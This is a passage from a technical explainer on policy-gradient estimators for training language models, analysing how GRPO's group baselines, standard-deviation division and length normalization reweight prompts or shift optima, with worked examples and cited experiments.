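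Lower variance may not explain all of this gain, because the practical version also includes the answer's own reward and weight in its baseline, which biases the gradient. Li and colleagues treat this bias as negligible, like that of the group mean. But unlike the group mean, which shrinks every prompt's gradient equally, the weighted baseline shrinks some more than others. In the one-parameter policy with groups of four, their formula shrinks the average gradient to 75% of the true one at $p = 0.5$ and to 29% at $p = 0.1$, so it gives hard prompts less weight. This example exaggerates the effect, because at $p = 0.1$ one of the two possible squared scores is 81 times the other. Computing the weighted mean from only the other answers would remove the bias.

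### How many answers to sample per prompt

A group baseline is itself an estimate, which adds some noise. Zhou and colleagues analyze this noise by rewriting the RLOO estimate as an average over all pairs of answers in the group, where each pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_i - R_j)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j)\right)$$

Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic. The main part of its variance shrinks as $1/G$ and equals the variance with the exact expected reward as the baseline. The extra variance from estimating the baseline shrinks as $1/G^2$. For the one-parameter policy at $p = 0.9$ with groups of four, the standard deviation is 0.125 with leave-one-out and 0.120 with the exact mean. Without a baseline, it would be 0.015, so here using the mean as the baseline matters far more than the error in estimating it.

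In the arithmetic experiment, the group estimator came close to the exact baseline at $G = 8$, and the two were nearly indistinguishable at 32 and 64. But larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. With $B$ now standing for the number of prompts in a batch, the mean squared error of the gradient is roughly

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG^2}$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ the noise that would remain with an exact baseline, and $c_3$ the added noise from estimating it. If the total number of answers $N = BG$ is fixed, the three terms become $c_1 G/N$, $c_2/N$ and $c_3/(NG)$. Their sum is smallest at $G = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, whatever the budget $N$. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* uses a slightly different version, $1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$.

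Suppose half the prompts have $p = 0.1$ and half have $p = 0.5$, and all share the single parameter. Then $c_1$ is 0.0064 and $c_3$ is 0.071, and the second formula gives a group size of 4.3. The best whole number is 4. About two thirds of the groups for the harder prompts then produce no signal, but sampling more prompts more than makes up for this.

For a real model, one must estimate the constants from pilot samples. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* finds that removing the bias from the estimate of $c_1$ can make that estimate zero or negative, in which case the formula gives no usable group size.

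The training evidence for an ideal group size is weak. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 answers per update and repeated each run five times. Groups of 32 gave the best average accuracy at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. On the MATH dataset with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 answers and 128 for 4,096. The theory predicts no such change, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the limited number of prompts caused it. The change could also be due to chance, because each MATH result comes from a single run and all six group sizes scored within one percentage point of each other at the largest budget.

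### The claim that group advantages are biased

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) described the group-relative advantage as "inherently biased". According to the abstract, it is too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. The revised version limits this claim to mixed groups and states that the group mean is unbiased over all groups.

With $p = 0.1$ and $G = 4$, a group is mixed 34% of the time. The average of the group mean in those groups is

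$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar R \mid \text{mixed}\right] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G} = \frac{0.0999}{0.3438} \approx 0.29$$

The average reward in mixed groups has to exceed 0.1, because a mixed group of four contains at least one right answer. In nearly all the remaining groups, every answer is wrong and the mean is 0. The average over all groups is therefore $0.344 \times 0.29 = 0.1$, the correct value.

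Yang and colleagues argue that the error within mixed groups matters most, because only these groups update the model. They prove that right answers to hard prompts receive too little credit within these groups. In the example, a right answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.676, while its true advantage is 0.9. But nearly all of this gap comes from the factor $(G-1)/G$, since the average over all groups is 0.675. With leave-one-out, a right answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.901, which is slightly too high. Restricting the average to mixed groups mainly affects wrong answers, whose leave-one-out advantage averages $-0.37$ instead of $-0.1$.

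These errors in the advantages do not bias the gradient. Groups with identical rewards contribute exactly zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = P(\text{mixed})\;\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g \mid \text{mixed}\right]$$

In the one-parameter policy with leave-one-out, mixed groups give an average estimate of 0.262, nearly three times the true gradient. The other groups give zero, and a group is mixed with probability 0.344, so the average over all groups is 0.09, which equals the true gradient.

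### Filtering out groups with identical rewards

A run can make the restriction to mixed groups explicit by discarding the other groups and filling their places. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses a version of DAPO's method. For each place in the batch, it draws 12 candidate prompts and samples 16 answers to each. It keeps only groups whose rewards differ and leaves any unfilled places as zeros. Sampling the discarded groups still takes compute.

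If randomly drawn new prompts replace the discarded ones, the average over the retained groups is $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]/P(\text{mixed})$, where $P(\text{mixed})$ is now the share of mixed groups over all prompts. **The gradient keeps its direction** but becomes longer. If a quarter of groups are mixed, it is four times as long as it would be with the zeros included. This factor varies with the share of mixed groups during training, so it acts like an unplanned learning-rate schedule to the extent that AdamW doesn't cancel it.

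Filtering changes which tasks fill the batch. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) notes that each task type's share of the retained groups is proportional to its planned share times its rate of mixed groups. Two task types with equal planned shares and mixed rates of 80% and 10% end up with 89% and 11% of the batch. An unfiltered run has the same imbalance among the groups that contribute to the reward gradient, so filtering doesn't cause the imbalance. But filtering also removes the KL penalty's effect on the discarded groups. The mixture in the paper's own runs could not be reconstructed because the logs did not identify the discarded groups. An audit needs the number of discarded groups for each task type.

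A run that keeps sampling answers to the same prompt until it gets a mixed group is a different matter, because it **changes the weights of the prompts**. Each prompt's gradient is then divided by that prompt's own rate of mixed groups. With groups of four and leave-one-out, the one-parameter policy gives:

| Success rate | True gradient | After resampling until mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.251 |
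| 10% | 0.09 | 0.262 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.286 |

A prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time now has almost as much influence as one it solves half the time. Fixing each task type's share of the retained groups reweights task types in the same way.

Some methods deliberately give harder prompts more weight. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) replace the success rate $p$ in the objective with $\log p$, which multiplies each prompt's gradient by $1/p$. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% then counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. One way they implement this is to sample each prompt until a set number of right answers appears. They argue that groups with identical rewards often result from too few samples. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of their problems in one attempt but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. They report training up to twice as fast as with GRPO for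 the same total sampling. The extra samples change the objective if the code sums over answers, because heavily sampled prompts then get more weight, but averaging within each prompt only reduces the noise.

### What the proposed correction gained

Yang and colleagues' method, HA-DW, corrects the advantages using a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. It treats a prompt as hard if its group mean falls below that estimate. On hard prompts it scales up the advantages of right answers and scales down those of wrong ones, and on easy prompts it does the reverse. The adjustment is exponential in the gap between the group mean and the running estimate. If the estimate is 0.5 and the group mean is 0.25, right answers count 1.28 times as much and wrong ones 0.78 times, apart from a constant factor.

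When rewards are only 0 or 1, such a correction cannot turn the average gradient for a single prompt. For any function $f$ of the reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \left(f(1) - f(0)\right)\nabla_\theta\, p$$

The correction can only change how much each prompt counts. In the one-parameter policy it can strengthen both hard and easy prompts, although Yang and colleagues describe it as strengthening hard ones and restraining easy ones. With an estimate of 0.5, the update becomes 1.23 times as large both for a group with one right answer in four at $p = 0.1$ and for a group with three right answers in four at $p = 0.9$. The second group's update grows because the rare wrong answer has the larger score and the correction increases its penalty.

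With three models and three algorithms (GRPO, GSPO and DAPO), the method raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 points and on two coding benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.4 points. For Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO, the mathematics average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, and most of the gain on the MATH500 benchmark came from hard problems.

It isn't clear that removing a bias caused these gains. GRPO keeps the groups with identical rewards and DAPO replaces them, yet both gained about 2 points on average in mathematics. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave averages of 47.8 to 48.1, more than half of the full gain. Both results fit the simpler explanation that weighting the prompts differently helped on these benchmarks.

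## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean does not change the gradient's direction. GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes what training optimizes. If every prompt has a fixed right answer and the reward is 0 or 1, the division changes how much each prompt counts. If the reward depends on a random event, the division can move the optimum, so that training ends at a policy that scores badly under a correct reward.

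### Right-or-wrong rewards

In a group of $G$ answers with $k$ right ones, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the GRPO update for one prompt is then exactly

$$\hat g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the mean score of the right answers and $\bar s_-$ that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, the division lengthens every update, and it lengthens the updates from lopsided groups the most.

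As the group grows, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. The mean score of the right answers approaches $\nabla p/p$ and that of the wrong ones $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, so their difference approaches $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\hat g \;\to\; \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The true gradient for a prompt is $\nabla_\theta\, p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy solves it. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies this gradient by the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore follows the gradient of the sum over prompts of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the sum of $p$, as Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. The weight is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 7.1 for one that it solves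 2% or 98% of the time, so the division favors nearly solved prompts as much as nearly hopeless ones.

The arcsine function increases with $p$, so each prompt keeps its own optimum, but the tradeoff between prompts changes. Suppose a step raises one prompt's success rate from 0.02 by 0.01 and lowers another's from 0.5 by 0.03. Total success falls by 0.02. The normalized gradient weights the gain at $0.01/0.14 = 0.071$ and the loss at $0.03/0.5 = 0.060$, so it favors the step. The standard deviations change slightly during the step, but the exact changes in the arcsine objective, a gain of 0.064 and a loss of 0.060, also favor it.

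*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this reweighting a question-level difficulty bias. It proposes Dr. GRPO to remove this bias and another that comes from dividing by answer length. The paper's experiments removed both divisions at once, so they don't show the effect of removing only the division by the standard deviation.

Davis and Recht are less sure that the choice between the arcsine and the success rate matters, since a model that can solve every prompt has the same optimum under both. They see no reason to prefer the arcsine, but they think the practical effect of such a rescaling is hard to predict when a run has many prompts.

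### Small groups weaken the reweighting

The arcsine result describes very large groups, and at the sizes that most runs use, the distortion is much smaller. For any policy and any group size, the average update is still a multiple of $\nabla_\theta\, p$, with the weight

$$w_G(p) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\right], \qquad k \sim \text{Binomial}(G,p)$$

For a very rare success, this approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ instead of growing without limit, because a group almost never contains more than one right answer. The table gives the weight of a hard prompt relative to a prompt with a success rate of 50%:

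| Group size | Success rate 10% | Success rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.47 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 1.64 | 2.96 |
| Very large | 1.67 | 3.57 |

With two or three answers, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it scales them all by the same factor. The step in the example above is a net gain only if the 2% prompt has more than three times the weight of the 50% prompt. With groups of 8, the gain is 0.026 and the loss 0.056, so the normalized update opposes the step. Even with groups of 64, the gain is slightly smaller than the loss. Enlarging the groups to reduce noise also strengthens this bias.

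Bay and Yearick instead conclude from the same formula that hard prompts deserve larger groups. They calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs groups of 69 before the average update reaches 95% of its large-group value, while one with a 50% success rate needs groups of 11. But that large-group value is the arcsine gradient. Without the division, the average update is $(1-1/G)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$, so for a given group size it falls short by the same proportion at every difficulty.

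They also estimate how much the reweighting matters on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts at each. If each problem had its own one-parameter policy and the groups were very large, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of 8, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

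### Does the extra weight on hard prompts help?

That simulation is also the clearest evidence for the division. Bay and Yearick trained 6,000 one-parameter policies, one per prompt, for 150 steps. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

The policies shared no parameters, so raising one success rate never lowered another, and the simulation could not show the downsides of the reweighting. With groups of 8, the normalized update is also two to three times as long on average as the update without the division. At equal learning rates, part of the faster progress would come from larger steps, which a run without the division could also take with a higher learning rate.

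In a real model, the effect can be too small to see. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* compared standard GRPO with Dr. GRPO for 80 steps on GSM8K, using its billion-parameter model and the prompt with worked examples. Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% and 54.4% of the problems in two runs, while standard GRPO solved 52.6%. The gain is about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs. Dr. GRPO also changed the length weighting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

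If a run needs more weight on hard prompts, one more direct option is the $\log p$ objective of Xiong and colleagues, which doesn't also favor easy prompts. Weights chosen for a purpose are also easier to audit than weights that follow from the group size.

### When the outcome is random

A forecasting model reports the probability of an event, and the reward compares the report with what happened. Suppose the event has probability 0.7, the reward is the log-likelihood of the observed outcome, and the policy chooses between reporting 0.7 and reporting 0.99:

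| Report | Reward if the event happens (70%) | Reward if it doesn't (30%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $-0.357$ | $-1.204$ | $-0.611$ |
| 0.99 | $-0.010$ | $-4.605$ | $-1.389$ |

The accurate report's expected reward is 0.78 higher than the bolder report's. The bolder report earns 0.35 more when the event happens, which is the more common outcome, but 3.40 less when it doesn't.

The event resolves only once, so all the answers in a group face the same outcome. If some answers report 0.7 and others 0.99, the group contains two distinct rewards, and its standard deviation is proportional to the gap between them. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap and leaves only which report won. For the 0.99 report, a loss of 3.40 then counts as much as a win of 0.35. That report wins with probability 0.7, so the average update makes it more likely. Training continues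 until the policy always reports 0.99, although each step in that direction lowers the expected reward.

This example has only two reports to choose from, but the same cancellation occurs in a policy whose reports cluster narrowly around some value $r$. Raising the report slightly changes the reward at the rate $1/r$ if the event happens and $-1/(1-r)$ if it doesn't. The true average push is therefore

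$$\frac{0.7}{r} - \frac{0.3}{1-r}$$

which is zero at $r = 0.7$. The spread of the group's rewards is proportional to $1/r$ when the event happens and to $1/(1-r)$ when it doesn't, so dividing by the spread leaves $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ at every $r$. The push is always upward, and only the end of the permitted range stops it. For an event with a probability below one half, the push is always downward.

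The fault arises only when the answers in a group are all scored against the same outcome. If each answer in a large group were scored against its own independent draw of the event, the standard deviation would hardly depend on any single draw, and dividing by it would only rescale the prompt's gradient. A simulator could supply such draws, but a dataset of past events or experiments has only one outcome for each.

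### The calibration experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested this in August 2025 with four algorithms: PPO, RLOO, GRPO, and GRPO without division by the standard deviation. In their synthetic task, each of 10,000 questions belonged to one of 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen probability of a "yes" answer. The policy saw the question's category and chose one of 99 probabilities to report, from 0.01 to 0.99. It had a separate parameter for every pair of category and reported probability, so it had enough capacity to learn the right probabilities.

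The model trained with GRPO predicted 0.99 whenever the true probability was above one half and 0.01 whenever it was below. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO produced probabilities about as accurate as those from PPO and RLOO.

The second task used data from real experiments in which researchers reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes one at a time with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern described by 15 marker genes. The model could reason in text before giving a percentage from 1 to 99. Each group had four answers, and the test used genes absent from training.

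They measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bins and comparing each bin's average prediction with how often the event happened in that bin. The table also gives accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of predictions that fall on the correct side of one half, and AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher prediction than a random negative one.

| Measure and task | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | RLOO | PPO |
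|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, synthetic | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Calibration error, CRISPR | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| AUROC, synthetic | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, CRISPR | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, synthetic | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, CRISPR | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The synthetic error is about as large as complete collapse to the extremes would produce. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above one half average 0.75, and a report of 0.99 misses that average by 0.24. Accuracy does not fall, but AUROC does, because the policy no longer distinguishes an event with probability 0.6 from one with probability 0.95.

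Removing only the division from GRPO fixed the calibration, which is strong evidence that the division caused the fault. Clipping did not harm calibration in either task. However, the size of the CRISPR gap depends partly on when training stops. For the other three algorithms, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which was step 180 in each case. They evaluated GRPO at the same step even though its validation reward had begun to fall early in the run, so an earlier GRPO checkpoint might have looked better. That early fall is also a useful symptom to look for in an audit, where held-out reward declines while accuracy holds steady.

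### How overconfidence reinforces itself

Bereket and Leskovec explain the collapse as a feedback loop. When a policy makes every report equally often, the spread of rewards is the same whichever outcome occurs, so the division scales the rewards by the same amount in both cases and the policy starts to move toward the true probability. Once the reports gather above one half, the rewards spread out more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it, so the reports move higher, which widens the difference between the two spreads.

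A formula from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, makes the loop easy to follow, and it covers events with any number of outcomes. Let $q(k)$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's reports when outcome $k$ occurs. In large groups, the normalized update points toward the probabilities

$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

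where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the truth only if every outcome has the same spread. For the event with probability 0.7 and a policy whose reports cluster around 0.7, the log-likelihood reward gives a target of $0.49/(0.49+0.09) = 0.845$. When the reports reach 0.845, the target has moved to 0.927, and it keeps moving ahead of the policy toward 1.

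The problem remains if the reward is changed to another proper scoring rule, a reward that accurate probabilities maximize on average. Under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of the forecast, the two spreads around $r$ have the same ratio as under the log-likelihood, so the target is the same. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in their calculations for the Brier score, but they trained only with the log-likelihood.

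### A replication with a forecasting agent

In 2026, Ye and colleagues ran the missing comparison of GRPO with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log-likelihood. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search an archive of news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. The full training set had 1,028 events, many with more than two possible outcomes, and each group contained 16 attempts.

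With the division, the forecasts got steadily worse on both scores, whichever one was the reward. At the final checkpoint, the differences in both scores were statistically significant, but the difference in how often the model's top choice came true was not. Most of the decline was in reliability, which measures whether events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time. The model still separated likely from unlikely events about as well, so the collapse was less complete than in the synthetic task.

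In these runs the forecasts became too extreme, but with several outcomes the division can also flatten a forecast or change which outcome is most likely. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards have twice the standard deviation under the first outcome as under the other two. The formula then gives targets of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which make the second outcome the most likely. The target is reliably sharper than the true probabilities if more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

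The formula assumes that all attempts in a group see the same evidence. In the runs, each attempt searched separately, so the formula describes the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

### Rewards with more than two values

The optimum can also move when the right answer is fixed rather than dependent on a random event, if the reward has more than two values and the groups are small.

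Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer, and $-9$ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is right more than 90% of the time. In a group of two, the division turns any two different rewards into advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, so the gap between a wrong answer and declining is the same as the gap between declining and a right answer. The average update therefore favors answering as soon as the model is right more than half the time, however large the penalty. In very large groups, the standard deviation settles at a fixed value for the prompt, so the threshold is again 90%.

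*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this loss of information in training with different confidence targets. A higher target means a larger penalty for a wrong answer, but in any group with just two distinct rewards, the advantages are the same for every target. The target can affect the advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes. The proposed remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

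Rewards that depend on the other answers in the group also take many values. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates that, with a bonus for diverse answers and groups of four, GRPO's probability for one of two answers settles at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A Qwen3.5-9B trained with the division reached 0.695. For groups of eight, the calculated values are 0.792 without the division and 0.713 with it. The shift doesn't shrink steadily as groups grow, so a somewhat larger group may not remove it.

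### Controlling scale without the group's standard deviation

The strongest practical reason to divide by each group's standard deviation is that it puts different tasks' rewards on the same scale. Without the division, a task with rewards from 0 to 100 will dominate the gradient over one with rewards from 0 to 1, and AdamW can't correct this because it rescales the combined gradient of both tasks. The division also keeps the size of the update stable if the reward's scale drifts, so the KL penalty and the cap on gradient length keep roughly the same strength relative to the reward.

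However, the division also removes differences in scale that carry information. A group whose rewards range only from 0.500 to 0.501 gets advantages as large as those of a group whose rewards range from 0 to 1. This matters most when a second model produces the rewards and small differences may be noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) identifies the same inflation of advantages in image generation. It suggests filtering out prompts with little reward variation or adjusting the division.

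Normalizing across the whole batch keeps much of the benefit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that this is the usual practice elsewhere in reinforcement learning. This method subtracts each group's own mean, then divides all the advantages in the batch by the same standard deviation. Every prompt gets the same factor, so the relative weights don't change. For random events the factor still depends slightly on which outcomes occurred, but in a batch of several hundred events no single outcome affects it much. A batch with only a few events would bring back part of the bias.

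| Divisor | Weights of prompts within a batch | Optimum for random outcomes | Control of reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| One fixed constant per task | Change only between tasks | Unchanged | Separate for each task |
| Standard deviation of the batch | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged in large batches | For the batch as a whole |
| Standard deviation of the group | Hard and easy prompts gain weight | Can move | Separate for each prompt |

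Using a larger $\epsilon$ in the denominator is a compromise between dividing by the group's standard deviation and not dividing at all. Davis and Recht show that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the objective moves from the arcsine back toward the plain success rate as $\epsilon$ grows. With $\epsilon = 1$ and very large groups, a prompt the model solves 2% of the time counts 1.3 times as much as one it solves 50% of the time, instead of 3.6 times. The usual values, such as the $10^{-6}$ that Ye and colleagues used in their comparison, are far too small to have this effect.

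The choice of divisor probably matters little for a single task with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of 8 or fewer. For forecasts, confidence estimates or other rewards that depend on chance, subtracting the mean without dividing is the safer default. If the scale needs controlling in such a run, dividing by a fixed constant for each task does this without moving the optimum.

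## Weighting long and short answers

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, so when two correct answers to the same prompt differ in length, each token of the longer one gets less weight. This acts like a change to the reward.

### Three divisors

An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so the exact gradient adds the token terms up without dividing. GRPO averages them within each answer and then averages over the group. *DAPO* (2025) adds up all the token terms in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum length of an answer. Suppose a group contains a right answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 900, and the maximum is 4,000:

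| Method | Divisor | Weight per token, right answer | Weight per token, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Answer's own length × group size | 1/200 | 1/1,800 |
| DAPO | Total tokens in the group | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| Dr. GRPO | Constant × group size | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 |

The choice of constant only affects the size of the gradient, and AdamW largely cancels that effect. DAPO's formula divides by the total number of tokens in one prompt's answers, so a prompt whose answers average 5,000 tokens gets about a tenth of the weight of one whose answers average 500. Dividing by the total for the whole batch would give every prompt in it the same weight.

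The divisor a run uses can't be inferred from the name of its algorithm. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined the PPO code in five open-source projects, including trl, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. The paper suggests that the practice came from pretraining, where texts fill a context of fixed length, so the divisor is constant.

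### The reward that division by length optimizes

Write $T(y)$ for the number of tokens in answer $y$. With samples from the current policy and a fixed baseline $b$, the average of the length-normalized estimator is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(y)-b}{T(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y \frac{R(y)-b}{T(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(y)-b}{T(y)}\right]$$

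The reward and length of a given answer don't depend on $\theta$, so the steps are the same as for REINFORCE. The estimator therefore follows the exact gradient of a different reward, $(R-b)/T$. With $b = 0.5$, that reward is:

| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | $+0.005$ | $+0.0005$ |
| Wrong | $-0.005$ | $-0.0005$ |

Training favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. Every correct answer still scores above every wrong one, so a policy that could produce any answer would end up producing the shortest correct answer.

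The average length stays the same at first if the four kinds of answer in the table start out equally common, because the shift toward short right answers exactly offsets the shift toward long wrong ones.

The baseline can also change the expected gradient now. Schwab (2026) points out in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* that it contributes $-b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[1/T]$, which is not zero if the policy can change the length of its answers.

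This matters most for methods that sample one answer per prompt and use the mean reward of the whole batch as the baseline. Schwab's example is FlashREINFORCE, an NVIDIA method for training agents, which also averages the token terms within each answer. If the policy never solves a prompt, the altered reward is $-b/T$, and the average update teaches the policy to write longer wrong answers. If the policy always solves a prompt, the altered reward is $(1-b)/T$, which favors shorter answers. The true gradient is zero for both prompts, and neither would contribute to the update if the baseline were GRPO's group mean.

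Length weights do less damage in some other kinds of loss. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes a loss that squares each answer's deviation from a target. Every deviation is zero at the best policy, so positive weights cannot move the optimum, although they still affect which errors remain when a model is too limited to reach it. With a policy gradient, the contributions of different answers cancel at the optimum instead of each being zero, so changing their weights can move the optimum.

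### Openings that several answers share

Answers to the same prompt often begin with the same words. Suppose all four answers in a group start with the same token, and two are right and two wrong. With the group mean subtracted, the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. If every token has the same weight, the four contributions to the shared token cancel, which makes sense because the group contains no evidence about alternatives to that token. If GRPO divides by length and the right answers have 100 tokens and the wrong ones 1,000, the sum is

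$$2 \cdot \frac{0.5}{100} - 2 \cdot \frac{0.5}{1{,}000} = 0.009$$

and the update makes the shared token more likely. If the wrong answers are the short ones, the sum is $-0.009$ and the token becomes less likely.

Such pushes average out over many groups if every possible opening leads to the same mix of lengths and outcomes. They become a bias when openings differ. Suppose the policy chooses between two openings, and what happens after each is fixed:

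| Opening | Success rate | Length when right | Length when wrong | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100 | 1,000 | 640 |
| B | 60% | 1,000 | 100 | 640 |

With baseline $b$, the average altered reward is $0.004 - 0.0046\,b$ for opening A and $0.0006 - 0.0046\,b$ for opening B. A is ahead by 0.0034 whatever the baseline, so training ends with the policy always choosing A, even though A succeeds less often. The average length stays at 640 tokens, so a plot of length would not reveal the shift. A real model would also learn to do better after each opening, which could reduce the damage or hide it.

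DAPO's rule removes the push on a token that the whole group shares, because all tokens in the group have the same weight. It is still somewhat biased, because the divisor depends on the sampled lengths. In the same example, without dividing by the standard deviation, groups of four or fewer still move the policy toward opening A. Larger groups move it toward B, but with groups of eight the push is only about half as strong as it would be if the divisor were fixed at its average. The bias disappears as groups grow, because the divisor then hardly depends on any one answer. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which avoids the bias at every group size.

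### When the average update lowers success

A biased direction may still be an improvement, just a less efficient one. Schwab worked out when length normalization makes the average update lower the success rate. In his main example, an agent produces one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Steps | Altered reward with $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% | 100 | $-0.009$ |
| Right, short | 10% | 1 | $+0.1$ |
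| Right, long | 80% | 100 | $+0.001$ |

The baseline is the true success rate, 0.9. The average altered reward is 0.0099, so the long right outcome now counts as below average. It is eight times as common as the wrong outcome, so its logit falls more. The short right outcome and the wrong outcome both gain probability, and the success rate falls.

With these starting probabilities, the reversal occurs only if the short success is about 33 times shorter than the other outcomes. Schwab also checked a grid of 1,176 starting policies. None reversed at a length ratio of 10 or less, while 13% did at a ratio of 100. The grid was not meant to represent real tasks. A ratio of 100 is more plausible for an agent that can either answer immediately or start a long series of tool calls than for a model solving school mathematics problems.

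The reversal also depends on how the policy turns parameters into probabilities. Schwab proves that it can't occur if rewards are fixed at 0 or 1, the policy can set each outcome's probability freely, and training follows the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. Language models share parameters between answers and usually train with AdamW, so the proof doesn't cover them.

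Schwab then trained a small policy with nine possible paths, designed to produce the reversal. At the start, the cosine between the length-normalized update and the true gradient was $-0.15$. After 512 sampled trajectories, the average reward had fallen by 0.004 with length normalization and risen by 0.021 without it. But after 8,192 trajectories, the length-normalized runs were ahead, at 0.971 against 0.955.

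Step size may explain part of that lead. Schwab multiplied the length-normalized update by about six so that both updates were equally large at the start. Doubling the other update's step size raised its final reward to 0.972, although length normalization was still ahead when both used the doubled step. The experiment shows that a wrong initial direction does not guarantee a worse final policy.

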